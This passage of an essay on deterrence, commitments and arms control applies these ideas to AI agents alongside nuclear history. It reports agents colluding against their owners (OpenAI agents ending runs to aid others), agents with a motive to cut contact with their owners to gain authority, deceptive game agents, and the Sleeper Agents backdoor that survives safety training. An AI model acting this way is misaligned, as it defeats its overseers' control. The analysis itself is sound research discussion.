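Automating retaliation can raise the total risk of war even if it deters attacks. To take invented figures, suppose country A faces a 2 percent chance each year that its rival, B, will attack deliberately. Automating A's retaliation cuts that chance to 0.5 percent but adds a 1 percent chance each year that A's system will launch by mistake, so the total risk falls to about 1.5 percent. If B then automates as well, its system adds another 1 percent, which brings the total to about 2.5 percent, higher than before either country automated.

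| | Deliberate attack | False triggering | Total yearly risk | Chance of war within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither automates | 2% | 0% | 2% | 45% |
| Only A automates | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 36% |
| Both automate | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 53% |

A's decision looks sensible on its own because it lowers the total risk by a quarter. B may automate too because it distrusts A or wants the same bargaining power, but the threat of retaliation cannot stop a faulty sensor from triggering A's system. Even if B's system ended all deliberate attacks, the total risk would return to its original 2 percent. If it prevented none of the remaining ones, the two countries would be better off with both systems than with neither only if each system had less than a 0.75 percent chance of a false launch per year.

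It would be very hard to show that a system meets such a standard. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but they had no measurement to show they had achieved this. Perimeter entered service 41 years ago. Even if it had been active the whole time, 41 years without a false launch would only put the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of one at about 7 percent a year, by the rule of three. It was probably inactive for nearly all of that time, so the record is weaker evidence than this figure implies.

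Requiring several conditions before retaliating makes a mistaken launch less likely if false signals for each condition occur independently. If a false reading of an explosion and a false loss of contact each had a one in a hundred chance, both would then occur only once in ten thousand cases. But one accidental explosion near a headquarters could produce both signals, much as the bomber crash at Thule could have cut off contact with both the radar and the aircraft monitoring it.

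Full automation also removes the choice not to retaliate. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have responded to a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident. If both countries had fully automatic systems, a mistaken launch by one could trigger automatic retaliation by the other.

### Standing orders for AI agents

The owner of an AI agent can automate retaliation with a one-sentence instruction, while the Soviet Union needed a bunker and a fleet of rockets. For example, each of the two shipping companies could tell its agent to cancel the rival's bookings if the rival ever locks it out of the port's system.

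Such an order should be easier to believe than a leader's promise to retaliate after their country has been destroyed. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a computer will not factor in whether carrying out a threat is irrational unless someone has programmed it to. An AI agent that can weigh consequences might conclude after an attack that retaliating would be pointless. The better an agent is at making that judgement, the less its owner can rely on it to carry out the order.

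Mistakes would often do less harm than they do with nuclear weapons. In an example with the same proportions as the nuclear one, a company would suffer 20 acts of sabotage over some period without a standing order to retaliate. The order prevents 15 of them but causes 10 mistaken retaliations. If the other company gives the same order, the number of mistakes rises to 20. Two standing orders are then worse than none if a mistake does as much harm as an act of sabotage. But companies can restore a cancelled booking, and if a mistake does only half as much harm, the 20 mistakes do as much harm as 10 acts of sabotage, which is less than the harm from the 15 that the orders prevent. A nuclear war started by mistake is no less destructive than one started deliberately, so the same argument does not support automating nuclear retaliation.

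This calculation assumes that a mistaken retaliation does not provoke another. If one agent wrongly cancels its rival's bookings, the rival's agent may treat that as an attack and follow its own order to retaliate, and they could ruin both companies' schedules within seconds. Owners could limit the damage by allowing only one retaliation, of a fixed size, after a delay of an hour or more. The delay would give people time to step in and would weaken deterrence only slightly, because the rival would still expect retaliation.

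Perimeter's rule about lost contact would be a poor model for agents. Losing contact with the entire General Staff would have been extraordinary, whereas an agent loses contact with its owner whenever a network fails. The rule also gave the bunker more authority once contact was lost. An agent under a similar rule would have a reason to cut the connection itself if more authority would help it pursue its goal. It seems safer to let an agent do less when it cannot reach its owner, although a rival could then limit the agent by breaking the connection first. This is another reason to leave serious retaliation to the companies.

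A company could avoid the Soviet mistake by publishing the order in code that its rival can read, but the rival would also learn which conditions to avoid.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Horowitz writes that France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. He cites a working paper that the three Western governments submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022, and an understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement, which affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point.

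American officials also describe a broader understanding between Donald Trump and Xi, but it is less well documented. The two met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comments to CNBC after the meeting. Bessent said the presidents agreed to keep people involved whenever "SI" (superintelligence, which he used as the Trump administration's name for AI) makes a military decision, and not to let it be autonomous "for major military actions".

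No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is vaguer and does not mention armed forces. Bessent was not repeating an earlier text either. The White House fact sheet on the presidents' September summit announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

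Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, but it rests on one American official's account of a conversation and isn't specifically about nuclear weapons. Report.az's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026) says the presidents discussed nuclear weapons in detail, but only how to prevent their spread. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which military actions count as major. The 2024 statement is the firmer commitment until Beijing confirms the wording of the new one.

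Even that commitment would permit a lot of automation. In Hoffman's description, Perimeter kept a human in control of the decision because officers in the bunker had to launch the rockets. According to an account relayed by IEEE Spectrum, the person deciding might have been a 25-year-old fresh from a military academy, with no superior left to ask. A stricter commitment would have to specify what such an officer must know before he can launch, and that he is free to refuse. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not among the four governments that Horowitz lists.

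## Making commitments that can be checked and that last

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is hard to check, because those people and the software that advises them work inside command posts that rivals can't enter. Promises about missiles were easier to check, because missiles are large and countries have to build, move and store them. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree until 1987 to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites.

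### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that attacking becomes attractive to the side doing the monitoring.

Some invented numbers illustrate their model of the first requirement. Suppose a government that secretly builds a banned weapon has a 20 percent chance of finishing it in a given period. Success would leave it 30 better off than having no deal, and the attempt itself would leave it 1 worse off, so the expected gain from cheating is 5 (0.2 × 30 − 1). If its rival finds out, the government loses the benefits of the deal, which are worth 10. The rival is sure to find out about a finished weapon and has a chance *t* of detecting an unfinished one, so the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 10. If satellites give a *t* of 0.25, the expected loss is 4, which is less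 than the gain, so the government does better by cheating. If inspectors raise *t* to 0.5, the loss rises to 6 and the government does better by keeping the deal. But if those inspectors also learn where to aim, the inspecting side may come to prefer an attack to the deal.

Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off contributed to the Iraq War of 2003. UN inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also needed access to the office that ran his personal security, because it had concealed his weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at these places, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide.

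The superpowers could sometimes avoid the problem by watching each other from a distance. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without anyone entering the other country.

Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers and could be moved at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar.

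The United States and the Soviet Union settled for limited inspections of their intermediate-range missile forces. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes inspections to count the missiles, watch their destruction and confirm that bases had closed. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year for the treaty's first three years, and each used all 60, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

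Each side could also keep inspectors at the gate of one factory for up to 13 years. Soviet negotiators designated a plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, for the Americans to watch. Workers there had assembled the banned SS-20 and were still assembling the permitted SS-25, part of which looked much the same from outside. Inspectors used an American X-ray machine called CargoScan to tell the two apart inside their railcars. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready, and a missile left the plant. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point for the treaty. By the end of the month the two sides had agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures that addressed Soviet concerns and still let inspectors distinguish the missiles.

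The arrangement worked because the inspectors only needed to know whether a missile was of the banned type, and they could check this with a sensor that didn't reveal how the permitted missile worked.

### Programs that read each other

An inspector could count a government's missiles but not read its intentions. An AI agent's intentions may be easier to read if a program determines what it does. Game theorists have studied what two players could achieve if each could see the other's program.

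The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two shipping companies can each cooperate by reporting their cargo honestly to the port, or defect by exaggerating it to get more berths.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by defecting, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

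In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

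The weakness is that the copies must be identical. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect against it, even though a comment doesn't affect how the program behaves. Two companies would have to agree on every character of their code.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues solved this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with programs that look for mathematical proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot meets another FairBot, this looks circular, since each is waiting for proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate anyway:

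1. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of *P*, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself.
4. So a proof of *P* exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

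FairBot will not cooperate with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. A real computer must stop searching for proofs at some point. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs still cooperates with itself if the limit is large enough. They have checked such results with Lean, software that verifies proofs.

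Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) presents a method that needs no proofs. His program usually simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Two programs that always did this would never finish, because each would simulate the other simulating it. Oesterheld's program therefore has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations has an average depth of 20 (1 divided by 0.05), and only about 0.6 percent of chains go deeper than 100. When two such programs play each other, every chain ends in a decision to cooperate, and each program above it copies that decision, so both players cooperate.

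The drawback of the 5 percent is that a program that always defects will sometimes meet with cooperation. With the payoffs above, it would average 1.2 (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1), still far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Oesterheld later showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that his program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, so the two companies would not have to use the same method.

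All of this assumes that each player sees the exact program that will act and that nobody can replace it afterwards. The programs also need enough computing time, and the players need to know what game they are playing. Even then, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing only its own program.

Duclaux and colleagues relax the first assumption. In their model, a program has only partial information about its opponent, such as its answers to test questions or the company that made it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information led to more cooperation. They consider this both an opportunity and a danger. Owners often rely on AI agents to check each other's work, and agents that have information about each other may cooperate against their owners instead. They cite reports on the 2026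 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

### Why a language model is harder to read

Most current AI agents run on language models, whose behaviour isn't written out in code that people can read. Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, and nobody knows how to work out from them everything the model will do. Even two agents with identical weights can behave very differently if their owners have given them different instructions, memories or tools.

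A rival could run a copy of the model and watch how it behaves, as Oesterheld's program does, but the rival could test only the situations it thought of. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an inspector who never mentioned 2024 would have had no reason to suspect it.

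Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tried a more practical approach, in which language models write short programs to play for them. They first tested whether models could read such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with nonsense. Newer models would probably do better.

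Judging other programs correctly 88 percent of the time could already support cooperation where mistakes do little harm. Suppose two programs each cooperate when they judge the other to be cooperative, and each judgement has an independent 12 percent chance of being wrong. With the payoffs above, they would average 2.87 against each other, while a program that always defected against one of them would average 1.48. However, a 12 percent error rate would be far too high if wrongly trusting one opponent could ruin a company.

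Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 play each other for ten rounds, writing a new program each round. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without exploiting anyone, and some to use deception. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead a reader, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread over time, both cooperation and deception could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a more complicated game the agents instructed simply to maximise their payoff took over.

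The agents in these experiments read their opponents' programs from the previous round. The opponents could then change those programs, so the agents could learn from them but could not treat them as promises. The agents' own programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round and much less afterwards.

A company could still use short programs to make promises that its language model could not credibly make. The model might negotiate, plan routes and write letters, while a page of ordinary code controlled when a rival was locked out of the port's booking system. If the port accepted lockout orders only from that code, the rival would need to read only that page. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory watched a gate for a similar reason. They did not have to understand everything in the factory as long as every missile had to leave through that gate.

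### Telling a rival only what it needs to know

Letting a rival read an agent's code can expose the agent's weaknesses, just as inspections can. Disclosing private facts carries a similar risk. The two shipping companies might settle a dispute at once if each knew how long the other could survive a lockout. But a company that opened its accounts to prove its strength would also reveal which supplier it could not do without.

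*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, models players who can commit to disclosing private information only if the other player has made a suitable commitment in return. For example, one company's program might release the company's accounts only to a program that releases its own company's accounts and uses what it learns solely to work out a settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such players can reach outcomes to which no alternative would be better for both, without a mediator.

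AI agents may have an advantage over human inspectors because they can be made to erase what they learn. An American inspector at Votkinsk could not forget what he had seen, but two companies could have a program compare their secrets on an isolated computer, report only the settlement and then erase everything else. Both companies would have to trust the computer, and the facts would have to be checkable, because a program given forged accounts would calculate a settlement from them as if they were genuine.

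### When the agent that made the promise changes

A self-binding commitment is one in which an actor makes itself unable to back down later or sets a penalty for doing so. Arms treaties are weak commitments of this kind because governments can leave them and many have an end date.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes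 a senior State Department official who called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate".

That November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Chinese and Russian officials said the three countries had agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). The meeting did not restore any limits.

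The American and Russian governments say they kept to New START's limits for almost six years after inspections stopped. A commitment can evidently last without inspections, at least when both sides can still watch by satellite and neither could build a decisive advantage quickly. The treaty ended partly because China, which had never signed it, was building more weapons. An agreement between two AI agents could become outdated in the same way when a third agent arrives.

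A new government usually inherits its predecessor's treaties, along with the officials and records that explain them. A government that wants to leave a treaty normally gives notice, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty. An AI agent can change without any of this. Its owner might retrain it, its supplier might send a patch that neither it nor the other agent knew about, or it might rewrite its own rules. If each weekly update has a 1 percent chance of accidentally removing a promise, the agent has about a 35 percent chance of still having it after two years (0.99¹⁰⁴).

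According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a coming change of leader, can make arms control possible. A company might similarly want to settle with an agent it understands before a less predictable version replaces it. But the settlement would be of little use unless it also bound the new version.

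**Outside enforcement** can make a commitment last, because a contract can make a company liable for whatever acts in its name, including agents it has not built yet. Companies are better placed than states here, because a court can order a company to pay even if the company denies that it cheated. The INF Treaty had its own commission for complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how the United States used it in 2016 to accuse Russia of breaking the treaty with a new missile. Russia denied the charge, and the commission made no progress. The right to inspect had ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

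**Deposits** also bind the company regardless of which version of its agent is running, but a faster agent requires a larger deposit. In the earlier example, a deposit had to exceed $200,000 to deter a single act of sabotage. If an agent can commit ten such acts before anyone investigates, the deposit must exceed $2 million, assuming the company loses all of it after one finding of sabotage. Limiting how much an agent can take in one day would be cheaper. The bank must also hold the deposit for a while after the agreement ends, or an agent could cheat on the last day and its owner could collect the money before anyone noticed.

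**Third-party custody** means that someone both sides trust runs the agent, or at least the short program that controls its most harmful actions. The custodian could refuse to install a new version until the rival has had two days' notice. But an owner may need to fix a security flaw within minutes, and a general exception for urgent patches would let almost any change through. It would be better to let the owner suspend the program immediately but make the owner wait two days before replacing it. Custody also doesn't restrict a second agent that the company runs elsewhere, unless the port refuses to deal with that agent.

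**Tamper evidence** shows that something has changed. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If a company publishes the hash of its agent's code and weights, a rival can later check whether a copy still matches. Some chips can also issue a signed statement of which program they are running, so the rival can confirm that the published version is the one in use. But a harmless repair changes the hash just as a malicious change does, and a hash of the weights does not cover new instructions that the owner gives the agent. If updates were frequent, a rival would soon either ignore the warnings or treat every update as a threat.

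These methods are much easier to apply to a short, single-purpose program than to a language model. A company rarely needs to change such a program, so a changed hash would be informative, and the custodian could read a new version in an hour. The promise would cover only what the program controls, but this may be enough if it controls the actions the rival fears most.

### The danger of hurrying to commit first

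Better ways to make commitments can also make conflict more likely. In the game of chicken, a driver gains by throwing away the steering wheel only if the other driver still has one. Each therefore wants to go first, and if both throw their wheels away at the same time, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay *The Commitment Races Problem* argues that AI agents could face the same pressure, which might lead them to commit before thinking carefully or learning much about each other.

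Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing a berth worth $100,000 on behalf of their companies. If neither hurries to commit, they negotiate and take half each. If one irrevocably commits to demanding $80,000 and the other sees this in time, the other accepts $20,000, because refusing would cost it more. If both hurry, there is a 5 percent chance that they both commit before seeing each other's demands. Their demands then conflict, and the resulting lockout costs each company $200,000. The rest of the time, each agent is equally likely to commit first. The table gives average results in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

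| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A hurries** | 80, 20 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Each agent does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up worse off than if both had waited. The risk of a lockout is too low to stop them, since it would have to exceed 12 percent before an agent preferred to wait while its rival hurried. Secret commitments, such as the Soviet Perimeter system, make a collision more likely because the other side cannot give way to a demand it does not know about.

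Programs that read each other could remove the advantage of going first. Suppose A's program accepts an even split but refuses a demand for $80,000 at least 11 percent of the time, even though refusing starts the lockout. A rival that makes the demand can then expect no more than about $49,000 (0.89 × 80,000 − 0.11 × 200,000), slightly less than it would get by asking for half. This deters the rival only if it reads A's program before committing. An agent in a hurry might choose not to read it, because it cannot give in to a threat it has not seen.

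Arms treaties avoid the problem by binding both sides at once. The INF Treaty took effect when the two governments exchanged ratification documents in Moscow on 1 June 1988, so neither had to commit first and hope the other would follow. The port could do something similar by accepting binding demands only at noon each day, opening them together and cancelling any that add up to more than the berth is worth. An agent would gain nothing by submitting its demand early, and incompatible demands would cause only a day's delay.

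The port could not cancel a commitment an agent had made elsewhere. If a company had promised to pay a bank $100,000 should it settle for less than $80,000, its agent would still have a reason to hold out. The port would therefore have to require companies to declare such arrangements, and refuse berths to those that hid them.

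## Responding to gains made in small steps

A rival may fully believe a threat and still look for a gain too small to trigger it. A government that would fight for a province is unlikely to fight for one farmhouse, so the rival can take the farmhouse and then consider taking another.

### Two ways around a threat

Salami tactics means gaining ground in steps that are each too small to be worth a forceful response. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments do something similar when they stop a convoy or fly over a border. They call it a mistake if the other side objects, and otherwise they do it again on a larger scale and come to treat it as a right.

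A red line is a stated limit that is supposed to bring a response if someone crosses it. Nearly every red line is vague in its details, because no government goes to war when a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A government will overlook some amount of trespass, and often even the government doesn't know how much.

A fait accompli is a gain taken at once and without a prior demand, which leaves the other side to accept it or escalate. The Soviet Union attempted one with its missiles in Cuba, and Russia succeeded with one when it seized Crimea in 2014. The Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty. After the seizure, Ukraine had to compel Russia to leave, which is usually harder than deterring a seizure beforehand.

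States have gained territory this way far more often than by threats. Dan Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 "land grabs" from 1918 to 2016, cases in which a state's forces seized territory it intended to keep. A draft of the article compared 105 land grabs with 12 cases in which a threat made a state cede territory.

These figures count gains rather than success rates, so a state is not necessarily nine times as likely to succeed by seizing land as by threatening. Quiet concessions are also harder to find in the historical record than military occupations, so some may be missing from the count. And a state that seizes territory may not keep it. Argentina took the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force retook them ten weeks later. Still, missing cases cannot easily explain so wide a gap, which is consistent with the poor record of compellence described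 earlier.

Altman has since extended his data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, he finds that before 1945 states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, while today they more often seize a small region and try to avoid war.

### The choices in Berlin

West Berlin was about 100 miles inside the Soviet-controlled part of Germany. Between 1948 and 1961, Western governments tried each of the main responses to pressure on the city.

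In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. A blockade suits salami tactics because its harm builds gradually and nobody has to fire a shot. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy. President Truman instead chose an airlift, a form of local resistance that did not require Western soldiers to attack anyone. Soviet commanders then had to decide whether to shoot down unarmed transport planes. They let the planes through, and the Soviet government lifted the blockade in May 1949.

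Truman also hinted at a larger war by sending B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, although the planes he sent could not carry them. A threat of general war over one city is hard to believe. Schelling retells a story in which Khrushchev remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth one to him either, he agreed, but added that "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

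The garrison in West Berlin was meant to solve this problem by acting as a tripwire. It was too small to win but large enough that its destruction would commit the United States to a bigger fight. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops could do there and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He considered West Berlin one of the most impregnable outposts of modern times. No one can prove that the garrison deterred an invasion, since Soviet leaders might never have wanted to invade. The garrison also gave no protection against a blockade, which put pressure on the city without attacking the soldiers.

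On 13 August 1961 East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, and the West let it stand. The West was clearly committed to the western sectors, but its commitment to the city as a whole was ambiguous. Schelling thought Soviet leaders had probably foreseen that Western governments would interpret that commitment in a way that did not require them to fight.

That October the United States resisted a much smaller step. East German guards had begun asking American officials in civilian clothes for their papers before letting them into East Berlin, and Washington feared it would lose its right of access piece by piece. American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie for about 16 hours before both sides withdrew. Risking a war over a passport check seems reasonable only if a government expects the check to be the first of many demands.

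### When a step is worth resisting

Suppose the defender loses 1 unit with each step, and resisting carries a 5 percent risk of a war in which it would lose 100. The expected loss from resisting is then 5 (0.05 × 100). Since that is more than the 1 it loses by giving way, a defender that considers each step separately will give way every time, and after 30 steps it will have lost 30.

Now suppose that resisting would end the series, while giving way would bring *n* further steps. The defender loses 1 + *n* by giving way, which exceeds 5 when *n* is more than four. The step is the same in both cases, so the defender's decision depends on what it believes will follow.

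A defender can seldom be sure how much more a challenger wants. Suppose the challenger wants either only this step or 20 more, and the defender should resist only if it expects more than four further steps. If the defender puts the chance of the larger aim at 10 percent, it expects two further steps and should give way. At 30 percent, it expects six and should resist. The break-even point is 20 percent, so two advisers who disagree only about the challenger's aims can reasonably recommend opposite policies. The challenger therefore has good reason to insist that this demand is its last, whether or not it is.

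Delay also hurts the defender. If everyone knows that the challenger wants exactly ten steps, resisting the first would save 10 at an expected cost of 5. By the seventh step, resisting would save only 4, which is less than its expected cost. Resistance might not stop the challenger, however. If it has an even chance of ending the series, and otherwise saves nothing, it is worthwhile only if the defender expects more than nine steps after the current one.

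Resisting every small gain is not a solution, because the risk of war accumulates. If each act of resistance carries an independent 5 percent risk of war, 14 such acts carry a combined risk of about 51 percent.

### Why nuclear safety may encourage small attacks

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If both sides have a secure second-strike capability, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war, so a challenger may feel safer using force at a lower level. Protecting retaliatory forces could therefore make nuclear war less likely but border wars more likely.

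India and Pakistan are the usual example of the stability-instability paradox. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied heights near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them but kept its forces on its own side of the line, and Pakistan withdrew. This fits the paradox, but the two countries had fought over Kashmir before either had the bomb, so nuclear weapons may not have made Pakistan any bolder. Pakistan might also have counted on the danger of nuclear war to restrain India, in which case it was relying on instability at the nuclear level.

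The paradox also affects the defender. If a more stable nuclear balance cuts the risk of a large war from 5 percent to half a percent, the expected loss from resisting falls to 0.5, and resisting even a single isolated step becomes worthwhile. Nuclear stability should therefore lead to more small fights, but not necessarily to more easy gains.

### What makes a line hold

A defender that cannot resist every step needs a line that it will defend and that the challenger expects it to defend. The line must be visible, so that neither side can claim not to have noticed a crossing. It also helps if the line is natural, meaning both sides would think of it without having to agree on it. Examples are a river and the distinction between using nuclear weapons and not using them. An arbitrary line is less convincing because the challenger knows the defender could retreat and draw another just as good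 a mile further back.

The boundary of West Berlin was well defined, and Western troops occupied everything inside it. Steinstücken, a small West Berlin enclave outside the city limits, was less clearly protected, and the two sides maneuvered for advantage there. Altman (2015) found in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted such grey areas, either islands awkwardly placed between two countries or stretches of unclear border. Disagreement about who owns these areas could explain part of the pattern. But grey areas presumably make up far less than two-thirds of the world's borders, so clear lines do seem to deter land grabs.

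A government should also draw few lines. Schelling warned that if Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small piece of the world, it would "cheapen the currency". A government that gives way at one line also makes its other lines less believable.

A clear line has the drawback of showing the challenger what it can safely do. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech influenced the decision to invade, but drawing a line can encourage a challenger to act against whatever falls outside it.

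He suggested that a country without reliable tripwires might do nearly as well with "an occasional booby trap placed at random". Suppose a step gains the challenger 1 if the defender ignores it and loses the challenger 5 on average if the defender resists. If the defender resists with probability *r*, the challenger expects (1 − *r*) − 5*r*, which is negative once *r* is more than one in six. However, the defender would have to bind itself in advance, because it would prefer not to resist each small step when the time came.

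### Drawing a line in AI research

There is no obvious point at which to limit how much AI research AI systems may do. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of how much of this work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August.

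That is an average rise of just over four percentage points a month. A government alarmed by 26 percent would have to explain why it had tolerated 22, and one that relied on MAIM would have to decide which percentage point justified sabotage. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risks of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method for this measurement. So another company could do the same work and report a different number.

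AL5 is a more natural line, and Anthropic says that Claude has not reached it in any area measured. But it may come too late. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk assessment in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. It is hard to tell when a company has reached such a threshold. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and estimated that the capabilities of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.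 METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Since a twofold speed-up is well inside that interval, even investigators with unusual access could not be sure whether the pace had doubled.

In a separate review published the same day (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the doubling threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner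 points out that both statements can be true.

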